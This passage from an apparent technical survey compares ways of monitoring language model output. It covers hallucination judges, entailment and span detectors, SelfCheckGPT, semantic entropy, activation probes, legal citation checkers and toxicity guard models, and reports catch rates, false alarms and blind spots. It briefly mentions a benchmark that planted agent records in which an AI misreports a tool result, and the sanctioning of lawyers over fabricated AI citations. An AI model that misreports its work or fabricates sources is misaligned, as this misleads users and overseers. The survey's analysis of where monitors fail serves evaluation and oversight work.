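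Fan and colleagues looked at individual disagreements, and most of those about support were about how literally to read the source. The judge was sometimes too strict, as when it rejected a claim about a psychologist's book because the claim illustrated her advice with sample questions for physics students that the book does not contain. It was too lenient about a trademark ruling on the name "Fish-Fri", where it accepted a general rule about puns that the court never stated. The students disagreed with each other in the same way: one wanted the claim's own terms to appear in the source, and the other accepted the same idea in different words. The operator has to choose a standard before a better model could resolve these disagreements.

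A second test covered 100 legal claims. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of its verdicts about existence and 86% of those about support. The annotator reviewed the judge's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely.

### Entailment models, span detectors and judges

The HalluHard checker uses a general language model to make the final decision, but other options need less computation. An entailment model, such as the well-known MiniCheck, reads a passage and a claim and estimates whether the claim follows from the passage. To make some of MiniCheck's training examples, the developers took a real document and a claim it supports, then deleted sentences from the document so that the text stayed very similar but no longer supported the claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained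 on about 35,000 examples.

A span detector, such as the one in HaluGate, marks unsupported words in the whole answer without first splitting it into claims. LettuceDetect, another span detector, was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported passages.

A judge model needs only written instructions. *SHAM-Bench* compares all three types on the same 6,461 texts. The table gives F1 for finding sentences that contain a hallucination.

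| Detector | Answers from documents | Text from data records | Biographies | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

LettuceDetect is far ahead on the first two tasks, which use test data from RAGTruth, the dataset it was trained on. On biographies, it found an average of 34% of the bad sentences, compared with 77% for MiniCheck and 78% for the judge. The judge has the most even results, but only when it reasons before answering. Without reasoning, its average falls to 0.64, no better than LettuceDetect's.

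Training on the right data can make up for a small model. In *SIRIN* (2026), the small general model Qwen3-4B had an F1 of zero at marking unsupported text when given only instructions. After training on labelled examples, it reached 0.75, slightly above the 0.72 of GPT-5.4-mini with instructions only. The benefit may not carry over to other data. In *FISCAL* (2025), retraining MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims raised its accuracy from 72% to 87% on claims of the same kind, but only from 69% to 76% and from 59% to 63% on two outside financial tests. An operator with a few thousand labelled answers from its own service can therefore get good results from a small detector, while one without labels is probably better off with a judge.

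Scores for marking the exact words that are wrong also need a human benchmark, because people often disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov took 154 answers that several annotators had marked and compared each annotator with the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters and 0.29 when they required identical boundaries. The GPT-5-mini judge in *SHAM-Bench* scored 0.64 on the same collection, counting overlapping word fragments. The two measures differ slightly, but an F1 near 0.65 seems to be about what one person achieves on this collection.

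### Catch rates and false alarms

Three studies from 2026 give enough detail to work out catch rates and false-alarm rates. Two use LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim.

| Decider | Test | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA | 99.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact | 85.9% | about 27% |
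| Jev | The same 495 claims | 76.8% | about 18% |
| Two commercial decision models | LLM-AggreFact | about 67% each | about 11% each |

The first row comes from *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026). TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. As the judge, GPT-5 mini missed only 4 of 873 wrong answers, but it rejected 83 of 980 right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. TruthfulQA is close to the best case for a judge because the answers are short and the misconceptions are well known.

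The next two rows come from Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*. Jev is a decision model, which returns a choice from a fixed list with a probability and writes no text. It costs about 5 cents per thousand claims, against $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra. The two scored almost the same on balanced accuracy, the usual measure for LLM-AggreFact, at 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, and GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. But GPT-6 Astra also wrongly rejected more of the 297 supported claims, about 79 against about 54 for Jev by the totals Do Rosario and Atef publish, though they do not emphasise this.

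At a base rate of 10%, only about 26% of GPT-6 Astra's flags and 32% of Jev's would be correct. GPT-6 Astra would still be the better choice where a missed error is dangerous, such as in a drug dose, if someone has time to review the flags.

Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a checker that combines several models, tested two unnamed decision models on LLM-AggreFact. Their figures are averages over the 11 datasets, while the catch rates for Jev and GPT-6 Astra pool all the claims, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Their results also varied widely by dataset. The seven leading systems all scored 87% to 91% on RAGTruth but 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50%.

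Errors in the human labels may explain part of the difficulty. In *SHAM-Bench*, the GPT-5-mini judge marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that annotators had labelled as hallucinations. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the misses and attributed 64% of them to faulty labels. If that is right, the judge's real catch rate could be as high as 89%. But the review covered only the misses, and faulty labels among the hits would lower that figure. No person checked GPT-5.4's review.

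Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by planting the errors themselves. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, altered records of AI agents at work, for example by making an agent misreport the result of a tool. The evidence of each error was in the record, so a judge needed only to compare the parts. The best of 14 models scored 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, where guessing scores 50% and an answer of "uncertain" earns half a point. On altered encyclopedia passages and answers, where models can draw on what they learned in training, the best scored about 84% and most scored between 50% and 70%. Some of the planted errors were deliberately subtle, so these tests may be harder than live traffic. Even so, a judge that does well on short answers may do badly on a long record of an agent's work.

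All of these figures are for text, so they are weak evidence of how well a detector would check an image description or a speech transcript.

### One man's biography

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) reports a much higher figure for judges. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, asked dozens of models for his biography and marked the errors himself. He then tested five models as judges. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.93, and the other four ranged from 0.29 to 0.81.

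Monperrus knows where he studied and what he has written, so his labels are more reliable than those of an annotator who has to search the web. But the judges had an easier task than detecting hallucinations. Each received a list of the false statements Monperrus had already found and had to identify which of them appeared in a given biography. A judge could do this well without any facts about him, and it could not report an error that was missing from the list.

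A single subject also limits what the result can show. Many of the roughly 100 errors in the biographies involved the same few facts, such as the year of Monperrus's doctorate or the university that awarded it. A judge that recognises one wrong date will probably recognise it in the next biography too, so the test has fewer independent cases than the count suggests. Monperrus also has no known namesakes, which removes a common cause of confusion in biographies. The F1 of 0.93 shows that a strong model can match known errors to a text about one researcher, but it doesn't measure how often the same model would catch a new error about another person, a contract or a medicine.

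### Checking citations

Software can often check exactly whether a cited source exists. A court case, for example, has a name, a volume and a page number, so a program can look it up in a database. But software can't check as exactly whether the case supports a lawyer's argument, because that is a matter of interpretation.

Lawyers have good reason to want such a tool. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving invented or suspect AI content as of November 2026. In one, a US federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fake. In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

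A check that a source exists is only as reliable as the index it searches. The HalluHard judge rejected a real US appeals court decision because its web search found the ruling but could not confirm the volume and page number. A complete legal database would have resolved this. Strict matching also causes false alarms. The judge failed a citation to a physics article because the citation gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. An operator may prefer to report such small errors separately, since a reader could still find the article.

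A larger problem is that most bad citations now point to real sources. Fan and colleagues found that, on their research questions, 28.1% of claims by GPT-5.2 thinking without web search cited a source that did not exist or did not match the citation. With search, the figure fell to 6.4%, but 52.6% of claims were still hallucinations. A program that only looked up references would therefore have caught about 12% of these hallucinations, and about 24% of those by Claude Opus 4.5 with search. Fan and colleagues suggest that models often cannot open the PDFs they find, so they cite a real paper without having read the details.

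Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free program by two master's students, Adrian Lozada and Di Wu. It extracts the case citations from a legal document, checks that each case is real, and then checks whether the case supports the text that cites it. Ordinary code sets rules for the language model's output, and the program queries the model again until the output meets them. This makes the format of the output predictable, but the verdict can still be wrong.

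The students tried the program on 26 public court filings that contained false citations. It takes about eight minutes per document. The university's announcement gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate. Precision would probably be lower on ordinary filings, most of which have no false citations. The team has released its test data, so others can measure both rates. Until they do, a lawyer can use the program to flag citations that need attention but should still read every case before relying on it.

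## Detecting hallucination without a source

Many answers have no document to check them against, and searching the web for every claim is slow and expensive. Some detectors therefore use no outside evidence and look for signs that the model was unsure, in its word choices, its answers to a repeated question, or its internal activity. These detectors can miss errors the model was sure of and flag correct answers it was unsure of, so their accuracy depends on how closely the model's uncertainty matches its errors.

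### Token probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably put most of the probability on "footballer", because he appears so often in its training data. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the one it picks is probably wrong.

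The simplest score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the token that the model picked. A detector can average it over a sentence or take the highest value. Another score is entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the tokens it could have picked:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model completing "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates" with probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". The entropy is 0.90. If the probabilities were 0.9 for "raise" and 0.05 for each of the other two, it would be about 0.39.

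These scores take almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway, but they combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that a model can answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". If the three are equally likely, the entropy over answers is ln 3, or 1.10, even though they all name the same city.

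### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues wanted a method that needs only the model's text, because many commercial services don't return probabilities. They reasoned that a model will repeat facts it has learned but will invent different details each time it has to guess. Their best version works as follows:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. The model answers it 20 more times at a higher temperature, a setting that makes its choice of tokens more random.
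3. A language model compares each sentence of the first answer with each new answer and decides whether the new answer supports it. Support scores 0, no support scores 1 and an unclear verdict scores 0.5.
4. The sentence's suspicion score is the average. If 14 of the 20 new answers fail to support it, the score is 0.7.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. The table gives each method's average precision across all recall levels, in percent. The second column covers only seriously wrong sentences and excludes passages that GPT-3 invented entirely.

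| Method | All inaccurate sentences | Serious errors in mixed passages |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| Average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| Least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Language model with Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 65.3 |

The scores in the first column are high largely because 73% of the sentences were wrong. The second column is closer to the work of a real monitor, which has to find errors in mostly sound text, and there the best version without a source scores 53%. Checking against a source is still better where one exists. The score rose to 65% when the language model compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples.

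Manakul and colleagues also scored GPT-3's text with token probabilities from an open model, LLaMA, as an operator might if GPT-3's own probabilities were unavailable. The average-probability score reached 75.4% on the first task, barely above guessing. LLaMA may assign a token a low probability simply because of a difference in style.

The method takes a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking a typical passage requires generating 20 more passages and making about 160 comparisons. Fewer samples may be enough, though. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between the automatic and human scores for whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

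### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT checks one answer against the others. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, measures how much the answers disagree as a group. It applies the entropy formula to meanings instead of tokens:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match.
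3. Each group gets a probability *p*. The full version adds up the probabilities of the answers in the group. A discrete version uses the group's share of the ten answers, so it works with text alone, and it performs about as well.
4. The detector computes H = −Σ *p* ln *p* over the groups and flags the question if H is above a threshold.

Chaturvedi and colleagues work through a clinical question for which the ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one.

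| Group | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The result is 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The score applies to the question and does not identify the correct group. Group A may be correct, or all three may be wrong.

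The grouping step is easy to get wrong. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The answers differ by one letter, so a method that groups by general similarity could merge them. Pesaranghader and Li describe a version that seems more prone to this mistake because it groups answers by embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. A strict method can instead separate answers that agree. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, Farquhar and colleagues' method put the answers in separate groups and raised a false alarm. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, keeps the formula but uses a different entailment model from some earlier versions, so its scores may differ from theirs.

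Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) averaged 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.69 for ordinary entropy over whole answers, and 0.70 for asking the model for the probability that its own answer was true. Semantic entropy kept its advantage in models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but all six models date from 2023, and the answers were about a sentence long.

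Longer answers take more work to check, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of that person's life. Farquhar and colleagues split a long answer into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. For a biography with seven claims and two questions per claim, the method requires 42 extra answers.

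Even the short version multiplies the cost of a service. Drawing ten samples for each of 100,000 questions takes a million extra generations. Sorting each set of ten answers then takes between 18 entailment checks, if they all agree, and 90, if they all differ and the software always tests both directions. The samples can run in parallel, so the user's waiting time increases less than the cost.

### Errors that repeat

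If the model gives the same drug dose all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero whether the dose is right or wrong, because there is only one group, its *p* is 1, and ln 1 is 0. The method detects arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. They state that it does not address errors a model has learned from its training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the size of this blind spot. They called an error consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They then tested detectors separately on consistent errors and on errors that varied. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. (A probe is a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.)

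| Detector | Consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe plus a second model's activity | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting errors that vary across samples, but it does worse than chance on consistent errors. It scores below 0.5 on these because consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious.

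Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of errors as models get larger.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues used the second model's internal activity, but an operator who can't access it could at least compare the two models' answers.

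Pesaranghader and Li recommend measuring calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If answers given with 92% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the model is overconfident by 17 percentage points. An operator can learn from this gap that confident answers are less reliable than they look, but not which ones are wrong. Measuring calibration also requires labelled answers.

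Long texts may contain another kind of confident error, in which a model builds on its own false claim. After inventing an architect for a building, for example, it may describe his training and other work in details that fit together. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) used four Qwen3 models to compare the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly followed it. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, which were also nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858). The entropy figures are averages over false claims only, so they don't show what share of errors a detector would catch, but they suggest that a threshold set on isolated errors would miss many of the errors that follow.

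### Probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether a statement is false. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of hallucination = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so a probe can score each token during generation with almost no extra computation.

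Most of the effort goes into labelling the training data, before the probe is used. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had open models write long answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for the names, dates, citations and similar details in each answer and labelled those it could not support. The probe learned to predict these labels. Each detail gets the score of the token that the probe rates most likely to be hallucinated, because the error may be in only part of the detail, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002".

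The table gives each detector's catch rate on Llama-3.3-70B when its threshold is set to allow a 10% false-alarm rate. The "adapted" probe also involves small trained changes to the model, which improve detection but can alter what the model writes.

| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 30% | 24% | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
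| Linear probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 71% | 95% |

In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, however, semantic entropy scored 0.79 and a simple probe scored 0.69. Their probe was trained on only 400 examples per dataset and judged whole answers, whereas Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on about 25,000 answers with every detail labelled. Smaller training sets can still work, as 2,000 labelled answers per model were enough to reach AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on three other models.

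On long factual answers, the adapted probe's precision would be 64% if 20% of the details were false and 28% if 5% were. The labels contain errors, so they can't provide a precise measure of the probe's accuracy. When Obeso and colleagues planted mistakes in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

A probe for false details can also miss a false connection between real ones. In the lighthouse example, Anna Reid and the harbour wall both exist, and the error is the claim that she designed it. Obeso and colleagues say their labels sometimes cover whole phrases that state such a connection, but their probe does not target these phrases.

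Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probe to stop hallucinated answers. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The system replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as a token's probe score crossed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers judge the method not yet reliable enough for production.

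### What happens to the flagged claims

A system can ask the model to repair a flagged answer instead of abandoning it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the interpretability company Goodfire using Google's Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. If the estimate reaches 0.7, the model has to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. The system can insert the repair into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

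Prasad and colleagues also trained the model to make better repairs, using two more probes to score its attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search graded the results. With repairs inserted, the best version had these averages per answer:

| | Per answer |
|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 59 |
| Hallucinated claims | 9.6 |
| Caught | 5.4 |
| Missed | 4.2 |
| False alarms | 0.9 |

Precision is about 85% and the catch rate is 56%. The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 in an earlier test, but Gemini had already marked where each claim began and ended. In use, the first probe has to find the claims, and the trained model's activations differ from those the probes learned from.

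The model corrected 22% of the caught hallucinations and properly retracted 36%. It mishandled the other 42%, for example by replacing one error with another. The probes caught only 56% of all hallucinations in the model's answers, so the system resolved about a third of the total.

Prasad and colleagues nevertheless report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model produced. Most of that reduction, 35 percentage points, came from the effect of the inserted repairs on the rest of the answer, because the model made fewer false claims after a retraction or two. Repairing the flagged claims themselves contributed 13 points, and training contributed 10 by making the model slightly more accurate even without repairs. The same monitoring and inserted repairs cut hallucinations by about 31% with the original model, so an operator can get roughly half of the benefit without the training.

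False alarms also damaged true claims. The untrained model kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, while the trained model kept almost none, probably because the training reward for keeping a flagged claim was zero. The trained model needlessly retracted or corrected nearly one true claim per answer, while resolving about three hallucinations. The 58% figure already includes these damaged claims as errors.

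The grading is also weak because Gemini labeled the probes' training data and then judged the finished system with the same instructions, so a mistake that Gemini makes regularly could count as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces the risk.

### Moving a probe to new questions

A probe can learn clues that are specific to its training questions. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Readable but Not Controllable* with four medical datasets. MedMCQA and MedQA contain exam questions, and the two parts of PubMedQA contain questions about research papers, one generated automatically and the other labelled by experts. The table gives the AUC of probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

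| Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.859 | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.630 |
| MedQA | 0.821 | 0.785 | 0.695 | 0.608 |
| PubMedQA, automatic | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.974 | 0.709 |
| PubMedQA, expert | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.903 | 0.834 |

The MedMCQA probe falls from 0.859 on its own dataset to 0.630 on the expert-labelled questions. A probe trained on those questions reaches 0.834 on them, so the drop comes from the change of dataset, not from harder questions. Probes trained on one exam work fairly well on the other, but probes trained on research questions do little better than guessing on either exam. All four datasets are medical, so the drop could be larger between fields, such as from medicine to law.

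The other three models did worse still. The probe for PMC-LLaMA-7B, a model trained on medical papers, scored 0.600 on MedMCQA when trained on that dataset and between 0.49 and 0.55 on the other datasets. Its headline AUC, for all the datasets together, was higher, at 0.767. But PMC-LLaMA got about 75% of MedQA questions wrong and only 7% of the automatic PubMedQA questions, so a detector can do well on the combined data just by recognising which dataset a question came from. Ranking the answers only by their dataset's error rate would give an AUC of about 0.76.

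Vankadaru and colleagues also report precision at fixed catch rates. They conclude that Llama's probe produces more false alarms than PMC-LLaMA's, but they don't account for the base rates. The formula from the first section gives the false-alarm rate that corresponds to each precision figure.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | PMC-LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of wrong answers | 21% | 57% |
| Precision at 50% catch rate | 58% | 76% |
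| Implied false-alarm rate | 9% | 21% |
| Precision at 90% catch rate | 41% | 74% |
| Implied false-alarm rate | 33% | 43% |

Llama's probe flags a smaller share of correct answers at both settings. Its precision is lower only because Llama makes fewer errors. Even so, catching 90% of the errors means flagging a third of the correct answers.

Vankadaru and colleagues found the signal but did not find a way to use it to remove the errors. While the model was answering, they adjusted the neurons most closely associated with hallucination, and the effect was about the same as adjusting random neurons. None of 16 comparisons showed a reliable improvement. They changed only one layer at a time, so other kinds of adjustment may work better.

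Probes also require access to the model's weights, or at least its activations, which companies that rent out closed models rarely provide. An operator can instead run the finished answer through an open model that has a probe. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, and the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was used on its own model's text. However, this requires running a second model, and every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model has not learned enough to recognise their correct answers. The method would therefore probably be weakest on the most capable closed models, whose activations an operator is least likely to get.

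## Detecting toxic output

A toxicity detector needs a policy that defines toxic content. Depending on the detector, that policy is a list of banned words, a large set of labelled comments, a fixed set of categories, or written instructions given to a language model before each decision. The detector rarely needs outside evidence, because the abuse is usually in the text itself or in the surrounding conversation.

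### From word lists to Perspective

The oldest method compares each word with a list of offensive words and flags any match. It is fast, and a reviewer can see which word caused the flag. But it also flags news reports that quote insults, and it misses abuse in ordinary words, such as "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote."

A classifier learns from labelled comments instead. The best known is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A program sends it a short text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and separate scores for attributes such as threats, insults and profanity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers used it on reader comments, and AI researchers used it to measure how toxic their models' outputs were.

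Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so in data where less than half the text is toxic, a score of 0.8 means less than an 80% chance that a text is toxic. Many researchers turned the score into a yes-or-no label with a threshold such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold.

The definition behind the score is also unclear. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotators could apply the label if either condition held. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. That matters little for short comments, but Perspective would ignore an insult in the last paragraph of a long chatbot answer.

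### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will close on December 31. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February and is not helping users move to another service. An operator who wants to compare next year's toxicity rate with this year's should score a sample of outputs with both Perspective and its replacement before the end of the month.

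Even while Perspective was running, its scores were hard to compare over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to provoke toxic text from models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity benchmark. A company that tracked its chatbot with Perspective could have seen a large improvement in its scores even if the chatbot had not changed.

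The obvious replacements have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers, which an operator can keep running unchanged.

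### Guard models and written policies

Guard models cover more kinds of harm than Perspective, and they can judge a chatbot's reply together with the request that led to it. Early ones, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, come with their own categories of harm. Newer ones, such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Shieldstral, use a policy that the operator writes in the prompt. A general language model can do the same job if the operator gives it a policy and asks for a verdict.

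| Detector | Where the policy is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The list | Match or no match |
| Perspective | Labels on training comments | A score for each attribute |
| Qwen3Guard | Built-in categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | The operator's prompt | A written verdict |
| Iris Content Guard | Training labels in 14 categories | 14 scores |

A written policy is easy to change and can contain exceptions. Bluesky's detailed rules, as researchers compiled them for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, allow crude language about a situation or an object but not as an attack on a person. But the model has to process the policy with every item, and Bluesky's runs to about 3,000 words and Meta's to about 26,000. Operators can store part of that computation for reuse. The person who writes the prompt also decides what counts as toxic, and Hartmann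 and colleagues note that prompts rarely have better version control than Perspective did.

### Iris Content Guard

Iris Content Guard, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, goes back to built-in categories and numerical scores. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a model for teams that review logged conversations. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation up to the end of the request or response that it has to score.
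2. A small classifier takes the model's internal activity at the last token, much as a probe does. There is one classifier for requests and another for responses.
3. The classifier returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category. The categories include hate and harassment, self-harm, fraud and chemical weapons, and one message can score highly in several.
4. The team's software takes the highest score and flags the message if it reaches a threshold. The default is 0.5, and a team can also set a different threshold for each category.

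All this takes a single pass through the model, with no policy in its input and without generating any text. The developers also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model, with the same policy. It generated an average of 627 tokens per item and used about five times as much computation.

The developers trained a probe on each layer of a 32-layer language model to predict policy violations. The probe on layer 18 did better than the one on the last layer, so they removed everything after layer 18. They then trained the shortened model on 60,361 examples labelled by a jury of language models, and on 106,978 more that a larger model labelled with probabilities instead of yes or no.

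Harm categories can overlap. A message labelled as fraud may also involve illegal activity, so training the model to score it low in every other category would teach it something false. The developers instead marked each harmful example as negative in at most one unrelated category and ignored the rest.

They tested Iris on their own collection of 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses, including borderline cases, some of which break the policy. The table gives results in percent. The "caught" columns show how many of the policy-breaking items each model catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 5% or 10% of safe items.

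| Model | F1, requests | Safe requests flagged by default | Requests caught at 5% | Requests caught at 10% | Responses caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8 | 11.6 | 78.6 | 88.6 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 8.6 | 46.6 | 87.3 | 31.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 11.1 | 51.2 | 80.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1 | 7.7 | 66.1 | 84.4 | 39.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5 | 4.8 | 66.1 | 74.9 | 35.4 |
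| Shieldstral | 73.5 | 17.4 | 40.4 | 55.3 | 65.7 |

### Why DeepSeek falls behind at the 5% limit

DeepSeek nearly matches Iris on F1 for requests, but at the 5% limit it catches 46.6% of harmful requests, while Iris catches 78.6%. The difference comes from how their results change when the team raises the threshold.

At its default threshold, DeepSeek catches 1,291 (calculated from its F1) of the 1,479 harmful requests and wrongly flags 148 of the 1,716 safe ones. The 5% limit allows only 85 false alarms, so the new threshold has to remove at least 63, and it also removes 602 correct flags. Iris has to remove at least 114 false alarms but loses only about 180 correct flags.

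DeepSeek's score is the probability it gives to the "violating" verdict, divided by the total probability it gives to the two possible verdicts. A reasoning model like DeepSeek writes out an argument first and has usually settled on one answer by the time it gives its verdict, so the score is close to 0 or 1 even for borderline cases. A false alarm may score 0.9999 and a correct flag 0.9998, in which case any threshold that removes the false alarm also removes the correct flag.

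Spreading the scores out with a formula would not help, because their order would stay the same. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tried temperature scaling, a standard correction of this kind, on six general models. It made their stated confidence far more accurate but did not change their decisions or the ranking of items by confidence. The probabilities in Iris's training data may have helped it rank borderline cases, although Ovalle and colleagues don't test this separately.

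DeepSeek also does especially badly at the 5% limit. At 10%, it catches 87.3% of harmful requests, close to Iris's 88.6%. Results also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. At the 5% limit, DeepSeek caught 55.1% at half effort, and Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% at low effort, up from 66.1% at its highest setting. Qwen's low-effort result reduces Iris's lead on requests over the best alternative to 8 points, from 12.5 in the main comparison. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-OSS-Safeguard both did worse with less reasoning.

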